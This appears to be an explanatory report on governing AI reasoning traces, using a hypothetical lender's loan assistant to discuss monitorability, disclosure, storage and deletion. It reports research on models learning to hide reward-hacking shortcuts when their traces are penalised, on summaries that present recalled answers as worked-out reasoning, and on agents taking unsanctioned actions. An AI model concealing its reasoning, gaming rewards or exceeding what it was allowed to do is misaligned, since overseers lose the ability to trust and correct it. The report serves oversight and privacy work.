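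Control over the trace can also spread to other models. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), the same OpenAI researchers found that student models trained on the traces of a more controllable teacher became more controllable themselves. A company that copies a model by training on its traces may therefore also copy the model's ability to leave information out of its traces.

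The lender has reason to want a model to have some of this control, because the model needs it to keep health information out of its trace. A model that has this control doesn't necessarily use it to deceive, and Davies and Bearman treat the ability and its deceptive use as separate matters.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, some faster than the institute had expected. The companies' own reports are more mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models and could complete many more tasks without a reasoning trace. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but said its traces were still legible and informative.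 Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less of it in the more powerful ones.

Most of this research concerns dangerous behaviour by AI agents, but it also applies to the loan case. If a model can add up the debts without writing anything down, even the arithmetic in its trace might be a reconstruction. The lender would then have less reason to trust the part of the trace that currently seems most reliable.

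### When the summary is tidier than the trace

A summary can mislead even when the trace is candid. In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, Claude's summary showed orderly working, but the decoded trace began with an answer the model had recalled. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the model had worked the answer out.

The decoded copy may contain mistakes, but a few wrong words wouldn't make a calculation look like a recollection. One example doesn't show how often this happens, though it isn't surprising. A summarising model has to omit most of the trace, and a good summary normally leaves out false starts and puts the remaining steps in order, which makes it easier to read but less useful as a record of what happened.

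An answer the model recalls from its training data may well be correct, but the lender would check it differently from one the model looked up. Suppose the model recalled a 40 per cent limit on debt repayments, while the lender's policy sets the limit at 50 per cent. A summary stating that the model compared the applicant's repayments with the limit would sound as if it had applied the policy properly. The trace might show that the model never looked the policy up.

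### A lead, but not a reason

Investigators can use a trace without assuming that it is faithful. If a trace mentions illness, an auditor can replace the clinic payments in a copy of the file and run the model on it again. If the recommendation doesn't change, she has spent only an afternoon on the test. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring traces can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving Hugging Face. OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

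The applicant can't run the file again, so a mistaken reason harms her more. If the lender copies the debt ratio from the trace into its letter as the reason for refusal, she may spend a year paying off a loan, reapply, and be refused again because the clinic payments were the real obstacle. A trace can suggest a reason, but the lender should test it before giving it to her, whatever its legal duties to explain.

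Models' explanations may be better than this suggests. Davies and Bearman cite work by Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 frontier models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. That supports using traces to decide what to investigate. But an explanation that improves predictions on average can still be wrong about the individual applicant who receives the letter.

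### The case for hiding traces

Providers hide traces partly because a competitor could train on them. Davies and Bearman accept this reason as legitimate, and OpenAI also presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cybersecurity. The usual reply is that copiers can rebuild useful traces from answers and summaries, so hiding the originals achieves less than providers suggest. Even if that is only partly right, a copier needs thousands of traces, while an auditor can learn a lot from twenty. The risk of copying is therefore a good reason to refuse anonymous customers bulk access, but a poor reason to stop an auditor from reading a few traces under contract.

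Traces can also contain dangerous detail that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues found hazardous information in reasoning traces where the model went on to safely refuse a malicious request. A model may have to work out what a request would involve before it can recognise the request as harmful, and anyone who reads that reasoning gets some of the information that the model left out of its answer.

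Supporters of disclosure can reply that the danger depends on the subject. The lender's traces are about debts and payslips, and showing them to its engineers wouldn't teach anyone to make a weapon. A provider might answer that the same model serves everyone, so someone could open an account as a lender and ask about weapons. That risk would justify checking traces on dangerous subjects before release, which is expensive and imperfect, but not withholding every trace about a bank statement.

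Another reason to hide traces is that the company then has less pressure to police their content. Once customers can read a trace, it becomes part of the product. An applicant who read "she may be ill" in the trace for her application would be upset and probably complain, which would give the provider a commercial reason to train the model not to write such things. The model might then stop mentioning the illness but still take it into account. I think this is the best argument against showing raw traces to the general public.

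The case for hiding traces has a weakness, because secrecy removes only the pressure from customers. OpenAI and Google both hide their traces, yet both have accidentally trained models on judgements of what those traces contained. A company could instead show its traces and promise not to train on readers' complaints, though customers would struggle to check that promise.

### The case for showing them

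Users can't check or remove data they can't read, so even a careful user would have missed some of the private details in the published logs. Providers can reply that context binding now makes a new block useless to strangers, and that users can delete blocks before publishing a log. These measures address most of the risk of publication, but the lender still can't tell the applicant what its own blocks contain.

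Deployers also need traces to find faults. When the assistant makes a bad recommendation, it may have misread a payslip, used an outdated rule, or followed a sentence that someone planted in a document. These faults need different repairs but may produce the same answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, says that OpenAI's customers are structurally limited in what they can monitor because they receive only summaries.

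A trace is most valuable to the lender when it raises a possibility that nobody had thought of. A provider could point out that the lender can diagnose many faults by changing one document at a time and comparing the results. This works well once somebody has a suspicion to test, but a year of bank statements has hundreds of entries, and nobody at the lender would think of replacing the clinic payments unless something had drawn attention to them.

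The argument that more readers catch more errors comes from computer security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Security researchers later began routinely publishing flaws, usually after giving the developer time to fix them. This helps other designers avoid the same mistakes, and it means a company can't rely on nobody looking for flaws in its systems.

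Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. The history of encrypted reasoning blocks supports both points, since outsiders found the flaw but the providers fixed it only after a second report.

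A provider can fairly object that Kerckhoffs was writing about the design of a system, not the messages sent through it. A trace is closer to a message, especially when it contains an applicant's medical history. The security argument is therefore strong for publishing how a provider encrypts traces and how its summariser works, but much weaker for publishing the traces themselves. More readers would find more faults in the model, but they would also see private information such as that medical history.

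### Summaries and access by role

The large providers have chosen summaries as a compromise, but their main weakness is that a customer can't tell what they leave out. A provider could address this without releasing any traces to customers by letting an independent auditor compare a sample of summaries with the original traces and publish the results. If the auditor found that the summaries omitted, say, one in five of the factors mentioned in the traces, the lender would know how far to trust them.

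Access by role is based on what each person needs to find out. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) propose that a system is transparent to someone to the extent that it can answer that person's legitimate questions, which come from their rights and responsibilities. In their case study, an assessment of a recruitment tool for a municipality, a candidate might ask why she was rejected, a recruiter might ask how the tool produced the candidate's score, and an auditor might ask whether all candidates are treated equally.

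In the applicant's case, the provider has the model's calculation, while the lender has the debt limit and the record of the officer's review, so neither can fully answer her alone. Brännström and colleagues warn that when a system doesn't contain the answer to a question, an explanation method can produce only an approximate or misleading one.

The principle might lead to the following arrangement for the lender. The last column is a policy judgement, and the lender and provider would still need technical controls to enforce it.

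| Role | Question | Would the raw trace help? | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why was I refused, and what would change the result? | Not much, since she needs a reason that someone has tested | The lender's explanation and a readable copy of her data |
| Loan officer | Can I rely on this recommendation? | Sometimes, for example if the model considered her health | Figures linked to their sources, and a way to refer doubtful cases |
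| Lender's engineer | What went wrong in these files? | Yes, as a source of possible causes | Raw traces for reported faults, for a limited time |
| Auditor or regulator | Does the assistant treat applicants fairly? | Yes, together with tests | Raw traces for a sample of files and for disputed cases |
| Provider's safety staff | Did the model do something dangerous? | Yes | Raw traces that a monitor has flagged |

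The loan officer is the hardest case. She is the only person who looks at every file, so she has the best chance of stopping an unfair refusal before it reaches the applicant. But if she read the traces, she would also learn about any illness revealed by an applicant's bank statements, and it might influence her too. Having her refer doubtful cases to a specialist who can read the traces seems the better compromise, though it depends on her becoming suspicious without seeing them.

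The engineer's access would be the hardest to negotiate with a provider, because the provider can't easily tell an engineer at a real lender from a competitor's employee posing as one. The provider could log each trace it releases and limit the number, which would leave enough to investigate faults but too few to train a model.

### Auditors, regulators and older models

Davies and Bearman want companies to give qualified third parties access to raw traces through an API, on clear terms. They name governments, accredited researchers, independent verification organisations and evaluators who work inside the companies. Without the traces, outsiders can't reproduce the tests behind a company's published figures. They also want these parties to see relevant details of the model's architecture, because a model might reason in ways that don't appear in the trace.

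Developers have already given METR access to internal models and their raw traces, under agreed terms, in a pilot assessment of frontier risks. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access when doing so is proportionate to a specific purpose.

Like the access in the EU's code of practice, these arrangements wouldn't directly help the applicant, who needs somebody to read one particular trace from the lender. A financial supervisor with access to disputed cases could do that if the block still exists and the provider agrees to decrypt it. The supervisor would also need someone who understands that a trace without damaging remarks proves little. Otherwise complaints could be closed too easily because the trace looks clean.

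Providers could also open the traces of older models, for example a year after releasing a successor. Competitors would gain less from them by then, and researchers could do large-scale studies of how summaries differ from traces. There is some precedent, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking to customers in 2025.

This should apply only to new requests sent to the old model. An applicant's illness doesn't become less private after a year, so stored traces would have to stay closed. Some details would also still be dangerous, and the traces might reveal methods that the provider still uses. Researchers would have to be careful about applying their results to current models, which may rely less on their traces.

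An older model with readable traces would be easier for the lender to investigate and probably somewhat worse at its job. That may be acceptable for a task that is mostly reading payslips and adding up debts. But the lender can already get readable traces from an open-weight model, so the change would mainly benefit researchers and companies that can't leave their current provider.

### Why penalising a trace can teach concealment

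Rules about who can read a trace don't cover what readers may do with it. A company that finds something objectionable in a trace may be tempted to penalise the model for writing it, which can make the problem worse.

A model learning to program by reinforcement learning might earn one point if its program passes a set of tests and nothing if it fails. An honest attempt passes half the time, so it earns 0.5 points on average. The model can also take a shortcut that always passes, such as copying the expected output into the program. Suppose the company training the model then starts deducting 0.6 points whenever the model mentions a shortcut in its trace.

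With the penalty, openly taking the shortcut earns 0.4 points, less than honest work, but taking it without mentioning it still earns the full point. Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common, so the model learns to hide the shortcut if it ever tries doing so. For honest work to score highest, the company would have to detect shortcuts in the program itself and penalise those.

Google did something like this by accident during one training run, when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its traces would have overestimated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't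 penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI also graded traces by mistake while training several models, but concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitoring. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The damage probably depends on how strong the penalty is and how often it applies. Nobody has established a safe amount, so it still seems wise to avoid grading traces.

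A trace can also become less informative even when nobody grades it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that flawed rewards can have this effect. It notes that the same model writes both the trace and the answer, so rewarding the answer can change how the model reasons in the trace. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* reports that training models on maths reasoning rewritten in a particular style or persona made their traces less useful to monitors, although the training data contained nothing about concealment.

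That result raises a concern about the privacy method of Puerto and colleagues, which also relied on restyled maths reasoning. Training without a monitor may not be enough to keep traces informative, so the lender might get better privacy but a less informative trace.

Some researchers think that companies should deliberately train traces to be open. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards traces that help a reader predict what the model will do. This restored much of the monitorability that some models had lost through other training, and it improved monitoring of undamaged models on three safety benchmarks. Unlike with a penalty for unwelcome remarks, a model earns less of this reward when its trace leaves out information that would help the reader. The training could still teach a model to be open only about the kinds of behaviour it covers, so a company would need to test the model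 on other kinds.

The lender faces a smaller version of the same choice. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model, it would do better to remove or relabel clinic payments before the model sees the bank statement than to just remove the training examples in which the trace mentions illness. If a regulator fined the lender for the remark in the trace and not for its effect on the decision, the easiest way to comply would be to keep such remarks out of future traces.

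## Storing, controlling and deleting traces

A lender that can't stop a model from writing about an applicant's illness in its reasoning trace can still control where that text goes, who can read it and when it is deleted. Most of this is ordinary information security, but reasoning traces are harder to secure because the lender can't read some of the copies and may not know that others exist.

Suppose the applicant with the clinic payments applies for a loan on 1 March 2028, after the AI Act's logging duties have started. The lender uses a hosted model and has arranged for the provider to retain nothing. The loan officer asks the assistant three questions, the model reasons about each, and the officer refuses the application that afternoon. The lender has to account for every copy of that reasoning until it is deleted.

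### Finding every copy

The lender starts with an inventory, which for this case might look like the table below.

| Place | What it may contain | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's systems | The raw trace while the model works; prompts and outputs afterwards, unless the lender has zero retention | The provider |
| The assistant's database | The answer, any summary and the encrypted blocks | The lender |
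| Request logs | The same, often many times over | The lender |
| Monitoring tools | Whatever the settings capture | The lender, or the company that runs the tool |
| Support tickets | Screenshots, or a session that someone attached to report a fault | The lender and its software suppliers |
| Backups | Any of the lender's own copies | The lender, when the backup expires |
| Staff computers | Session logs and downloaded files | Whoever uses the computer |
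| Shared transcripts | The whole session, including its blocks | Nobody, once someone else has copied it |

Monitoring tools are easy to overlook because a default setting determines whether they keep the text. Many follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs. Each record, called a span, describes one step, such as a request to a model. Engineers call a connected set of spans a "trace", so the lender's policy should specify which kind of trace it means.

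According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool should by default record facts such as the provider, the model, any error and the number of tokens. It should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs, which are sensitive and often large, unless a developer opts in. The same applies to what the model sends to other tools and what they return, such as the applicant's credit report.

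A developer who turns on content capture to debug a prompt could unintentionally collect reasoning summaries or, with an open-weight model, full traces. This is because OpenTelemetry's Python code defines reasoning as one part of a message, alongside ordinary text and tool calls. The code also has a catch-all part for provider-specific content, where an encrypted block might end up.

Some tools built on the standard reverse its default of not recording prompts and completions. Traceloop's *Prompts, Completions and Embeddings* states that its OpenLLMetry software records both unless the developer sets a variable to "false", and OpenLIT also records them by default. The OpenTelemetry conventions are still in development, and existing tools may keep following an older version. The lender should therefore check what its tool records, both now and after each update.

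A lender can look for stored copies of its assistant's reasoning traces by sending an invented application through the assistant, with payments to a clinic whose name appears nowhere else. A day later, it searches all its systems for that name. This won't find encrypted reasoning blocks, so the lender should also copy the first few dozen characters of a block and search for those. Neither search works inside an encrypted or compressed backup, so the lender must also ask whoever runs the backups what is in them.

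Request logs can hold a surprising number of copies, because a client that carries its own history sends all the earlier blocks back with each request. If each of n requests produces one block, block k appears in its own response and again in each of the n − k later requests. A log that keeps every request and response in full then contains this many copies:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

The officer's three questions leave six copies of three blocks. The public sessions that Panfilov and colleagues decoded averaged 47 blocks, and a session of that length would leave 1,128 copies. The lender can avoid the duplication by storing each block once and putting only a reference to it in the request log.

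### Classifying and storing a trace

A trace needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive material in the model's context when it wrote the trace, including tool results, earlier reasoning and saved information from previous conversations. The model may have repeated any of that material, and an organization that holds the trace only as an encrypted block can't check whether it did. A trace may need a higher classification than its sources, since a model can infer an illness from documents that don't mention one.

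The three risk groups that Ahrend and colleagues used to weight their filter scores are a reasonable starting point for the classes. Their threat model includes people who later access stored traces through debugging or review tools, so the groups also suit decisions about storage. But there is no group for health, so the lender would have to add one at the top.

This rule puts nearly all the lender's traces in the highest class, because nearly every file contains bank statements. Staff tend to work around controls that slow down every small repair. The lender should therefore arrange routine work so that it rarely requires a trace.

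For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the monitoring record. An engineer can then see that a request failed after 40 seconds, but not whose bank statement it concerned. The software that uploads the content can also redact it. However, the upload is meant to work independently of the settings for recording content, so turning those off may not stop it.

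The lender should encrypt the stored content with a separate key for each application. It can generate a random key for the applicant's case, encrypt her blocks and summaries with it, and keep the key in a different system. A thief who copies the database then can't read any of the content without a key, and a single stolen key exposes only one case. A software company that serves several lenders would also need separate keys for each lender.

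When the lender encrypts blocks that the provider has already encrypted, a thief who has found a way to replay them must still break the lender's layer first. The second layer doesn't protect a session that an employee publishes, because the employee exports it in the form the provider accepts.

Separate keys also make deletion easier. Removing one applicant's data from a year of backups is slow and error-prone, but destroying her key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once. The lender has to keep the key out of those backups and protect it from accidental loss, which would also make the record unreadable.

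### A log that shows tampering

The lender also keeps an event log of what the assistant and the officer did. Someone with access to the log might want to change it after a complaint. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by linking each entry to all the earlier ones, much as a provider can link the reasoning blocks in a conversation.

Write eₙ for the n-th entry and hₙ for the hash stored beside it. The server starts with a fixed value, h₀, and calculates each hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

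hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 14:02:10: the assistant receives the applicant's file | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
| e₂ | 14:03:05: the assistant recommends refusal | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
| e₃ | 14:03:15: the officer confirms the refusal | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |

The officer took ten seconds, which suggests that she didn't review the file. Suppose the applicant complains, and a manager changes the last timestamp to 14:23:15 to make the review look thorough. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a different value for h₃ and knows that someone has altered the entry or its hash.

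A careful manager would also recalculate h₃ and every hash after it, which would make the chain consistent again. To make this detectable, the server sends the latest hash each evening to someone outside the manager's control, such as the lender's external auditor. The rewritten hashes won't match the auditor's copies. A hash is usually 32 bytes long, so sending and storing it takes very little bandwidth or space.

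The hash chain only shows that existing entries haven't changed since the auditor received the hash. It can't reveal an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start. The manager could also rewrite entries made since the previous evening's hash, though the server could shorten that window by sending the hash every hour.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every later link, so the lender can make deletion possible by keeping traces and other personal details out of the log. Entry e₂ could contain a case number and the value H(block ‖ salt), with a long random salt stored beside the block. If a supervisor later gets the provider to decrypt the block, the lender can use this value to prove that the block is the one it received on 1 March. When the lender destroys the block and the salt, the chain stays intact and nobody can work back from the remaining hash to the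 block.

### Who may open a trace

The lender needs to protect summaries even with a hosted model, and with an open-weight model it would need to protect the raw traces too. To read either, staff should have to state a reason, get a second person's approval, and work under a permission that expires after, say, two days. An engineer investigating one misread payslip would then get access to that case instead of the whole database.

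In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic describes similar controls for customer data that it keeps for safety monitoring. It says that by default none of its staff can read retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. The company records each access in a log that it calls "tamper-proof" and says reviewers cannot suppress or modify. It doesn't explain how the log works, so customers have to trust this claim.

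The lender's access log should record who opened which case, when, why and with whose approval, and it should use the same hash chain. Somebody also has to read the log, because otherwise it only helps after a complaint. A monthly check of 20 entries might reveal that an employee opened a neighbour's file.

OpenAI is developing a different way to limit human access. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for misuse across several interactions. OpenAI's staff see only a short alert giving the category and severity of a problem, and can't read the conversation. The lender could copy this design for its own checks. A program could scan every summary and report "possible reference to health" with a case number, and a specialist would open only the flagged cases.

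Most daily work needs much less than a full summary. For routine use, the lender can give its engineers a copy that contains only chosen fields, such as the model version, the income and debt figures, the recommendation and the number of tokens. This is safer than a redacted copy, because redaction filters miss too much, especially remarks such as "she may be ill", and whatever they miss stays in the copy. The routine copy must also leave out the encrypted blocks.

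Engineers who need the full content to reproduce a fault can turn recording on briefly. Traceloop lets developers record content only for particular users or tasks. Its documentation includes a reminder to turn recording off afterwards, which is easy to forget once the fault is fixed.

### How long to keep a trace

The AI Act requires the lender to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, while the GDPR requires it not to hold more personal data than it needs or keep it longer than necessary. These rules conflict only if the lender stores the event log and the reasoning together. If it stores them separately, it can keep the log for six months, or longer if financial services law requires it, and delete the reasoning much sooner.

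How much sooner depends on whether the reasoning could still be useful. If the provider has agreed to decrypt particular blocks for an authority, the lender has a good reason to keep the blocks for refused applications until the time for complaints has passed. Without such an agreement, nobody can use the health data in the blocks on the applicant's behalf, so the lender should delete them when the conversation ends. The lender should also ask how long the provider will keep old decryption keys, because the blocks are useless without them.

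#### What zero retention leaves behind

OpenAI removes ordinary API customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Under zero data retention, it promises not to retain prompts or responses, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for review and reporting. OpenAI doesn't mention reasoning separately in that promise, so the lender's contract should cover it explicitly.

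Anthropic no longer offers zero retention for its most capable models on the same terms. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Anthropic's list of affected models has included Claude Fable 5.2 since 9 November. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the decision would be unpopular with customers.

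The lender can largely avoid this problem, because it doesn't need the most capable model to read payslips and add up debts. Anthropic lets customers turn retention on for one workspace and leave it off in others. The lender's programmers could use Fable 5.2 in their own workspace, while the loan assistant runs on a less capable model in a workspace with zero retention.

Both companies are also moving towards letting customers hold the data. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the content that the automated checks need stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offer a similar choice. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but customers who keep the data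 in their own cloud account pay for storing, reading, writing and transferring it.

These arrangements keep the content away from the provider's staff, but the lender may have to retain more than it did before. "Zero retention" refers only to the provider, but an applicant who reads it in a privacy notice could easily think nobody has a copy. The lender should tell her how long it keeps its own copy.

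#### When a court forbids deletion

A court can override a provider's deletion policy in a case that doesn't involve the customer. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, asked the court to make it preserve all its output logs. In January 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

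On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. She noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set such data aside without an order. The order doesn't mention reasoning, so it is unclear whether hidden traces counted as output log data.

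According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered most ChatGPT subscribers and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored data to preserve. The order would have applied to a lender using the ordinary API, and any promise to applicants that the provider deleted their data within 30 days would have been false for more than four months.

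OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required the company to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to listed websites, wherever those accounts were. It said it stored the remaining data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it.

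Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text. In July, the publishers asked for sanctions. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them. O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence".

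For the lender, this is a strong argument for zero retention, since an order against the provider can't cover data the provider never stored. The lender could still receive its own order, for example if the applicant sues for discrimination. It should then be able to suspend deletion for her case alone, which is simple if each case has its own key and deletion date. A company that can offer a judge a narrow way to preserve evidence may have a better chance of avoiding a broad order.

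The lender can keep an encrypted block for years, but nobody will be able to read it if the provider retires the key. The lender should therefore ask the provider to decrypt the relevant blocks, or at least to keep the key, as soon as a dispute begins.

#### Deleting a block that nobody can read

Encrypted blocks make it hard to honour a request for partial deletion. Suppose the applicant asks the lender to erase any mention of her illness, and the lender has no legal reason to keep it. The lender can find and remove a sentence in a summary, but it can't search an encrypted block, so it has to assume that every block from her case mentions the illness and delete them all.

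To delete a customer's reasoning traces, a company has to know which encrypted blocks are hers. It can't search the blocks by name, so it should label each one with the case number when it arrives. If an unlabeled copy ends up in a support ticket or on an engineer's laptop, it is almost impossible to connect with her later. The model provider could make such a copy useless by retiring the encryption key, but it would do so on its own schedule and for many customers at once.

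The next table shows the rest of the applicant's case, assuming that the provider has agreed to decrypt blocks for an authority, that the lender allows three months for complaints, and that it keeps backups of its keys for 30 days. Both periods are invented.

| Date in 2028 | What the lender does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Encrypts the blocks and summary with a key for this application, and logs the events | The encrypted content, its backups, working copies and the event log |
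| 2 March | Deletes the working copies from the assistant's server and the officer's computer | The encrypted content, its backups and the event log |
| 1 June | Destroys the key and the stored content, as no complaint has arrived | Unreadable backups, a backup of the key, and the event log |
| 1 July | Lets the last backup of the key expire | Unreadable backups and the event log |
| 1 September | Deletes the event log, unless another law requires it | No usable copy of the reasoning |

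The last recoverable copy disappears on 1 July, a month after the lender thinks it has deleted the trace. If the applicant complained in May, the lender would keep her content and key until the dispute ended and leave everyone else's schedule unchanged. Her bank statements follow a separate schedule as part of the loan file, so deleting the trace doesn't delete the record of her clinic payments.

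### Before sharing a session

The same blocks also cause trouble when the lender shares a session with someone else, such as a software supplier or a researcher. Cleaning the visible text doesn't change the blocks, so the lender should remove them all first.

Panfilov and colleagues also advise companies not to keep raw API transcripts in shared workspaces or version control systems, which programmers use to track changes to files. Version control is especially risky because it keeps old versions, so a block deleted from the current file can still be recovered from an earlier one.

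The safest way to prepare a session for sharing is to build a new file containing only the visible messages, then clean those messages and have a person read them. An ordinary script should do the copying, because an assistant asked to clean the session may list the secrets in a new reasoning block. Recipients can't resume the session with its earlier reasoning, but most only want to read it.

### When a trace gets out

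Suppose an engineer posts the applicant's session on a public forum to ask why the assistant is slow, replacing the applicant's name but leaving the blocks in. The lender should take the post down immediately and assume that someone has already copied it.

The lender then has to work out what the post exposed. It can't read the blocks, and the visible text doesn't reliably show what they contain, so it should list everything the model had access to, including the bank statements and the credit report. Panfilov and colleagues would assume such exposure even if a company had only stored the transcript with its blocks. That assumption is right for a public post, but it seems too strict for a private log unless there are signs that an outsider reached the log.

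The lender should also replace any password or access key that was in the model's context. One block the researchers decoded contained the address of a live database. The assistant's key for fetching credit reports should never reach the model, because the lender's own software can make the request and pass on only the result. The lender should also ask the provider whether it can revoke the exposed blocks.

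Under the GDPR, the lender normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, as it may well be when bank statements suggest an illness. It doesn't have to tell them if it had made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encrypting it.

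Whether an encrypted reasoning block qualifies for that exception depends partly on when it became public. If it was posted before the providers fixed the extraction flaws of 2026, the lender couldn't rely on the encryption. A block posted in 2028 would be much safer, but the lender doesn't hold the key and can't test the protection, so telling the applicant is the better choice. The notice should say that the exposed material may include conclusions the model drew about her, since she might otherwise check only the documents she submitted.

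The lender should also warn the site that hosts the post and anyone else who could limit the damage. Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Hugging Face as well as to the model providers, and deleted the secrets they had recovered after classifying and counting them. After the incident, the lender should find out why the engineer could export a session with its blocks. An export function that leaves the blocks out by default would prevent another such post more reliably than a reminder to staff.

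### What each control costs

Researchers have tested several of the problems these controls are meant to address, but few of the controls themselves. In the table, "general practice" marks a control based on ordinary security experience rather than tests with reasoning traces. The costs are estimates for a company like the lender.

| Control | Risk it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
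| Inventory with planted test data | Copies that nobody knows about | General practice; the differing defaults of OpenTelemetry, Traceloop and OpenLIT show the need | A few days, and a repeat after software updates |
| Content recording off by default | Traces in monitoring tools | General practice | Slower debugging |
| Classification by the most sensitive input | Weak protection for traces | Tests with traces: models repeat private data in their reasoning even when told not to | Strict rules for nearly every trace |
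| Separate storage and a key for each application | One theft that exposes every case; data left in backups | General practice | Key management, and a lost record if a key is lost |
| Hash chain with outside copies | Undetected changes to the log | General practice | Very little computing, plus regular checks |
| Approval and an access log | Curious or dishonest staff | General practice, which Anthropic also reports using | Delays, and time to review the log |
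| Routine copies with chosen fields only | Unnecessary reading of private data | General practice; tests with traces by Ahrend and colleagues show that redaction filters miss data | Engineers sometimes need the full case |
| Zero retention at the provider | Data caught by an order against the provider | General practice; OpenAI reports that the 2025 order didn't affect these customers | Fewer models to choose from, and more storage for the lender |
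| Early deletion of encrypted blocks | Later decryption by an outsider | Tests with traces: Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 old blocks | Lost evidence, and repeated reasoning if a case reopens |
| Removal of blocks before sharing | Secrets missing from the visible text | Tests with traces: 64 of 704 recovered items appeared only in the reasoning | Recipients can't resume the session with its reasoning |
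| New passwords and keys after exposure | Break-ins with leaked credentials | General practice; tests with traces recovered 62 API keys and 33 passwords from user sessions | Hours of work and possible interruptions |
| Notice to the people affected | Harm that they could have limited | General practice, and a legal duty in serious cases | Staff time and some loss of trust |
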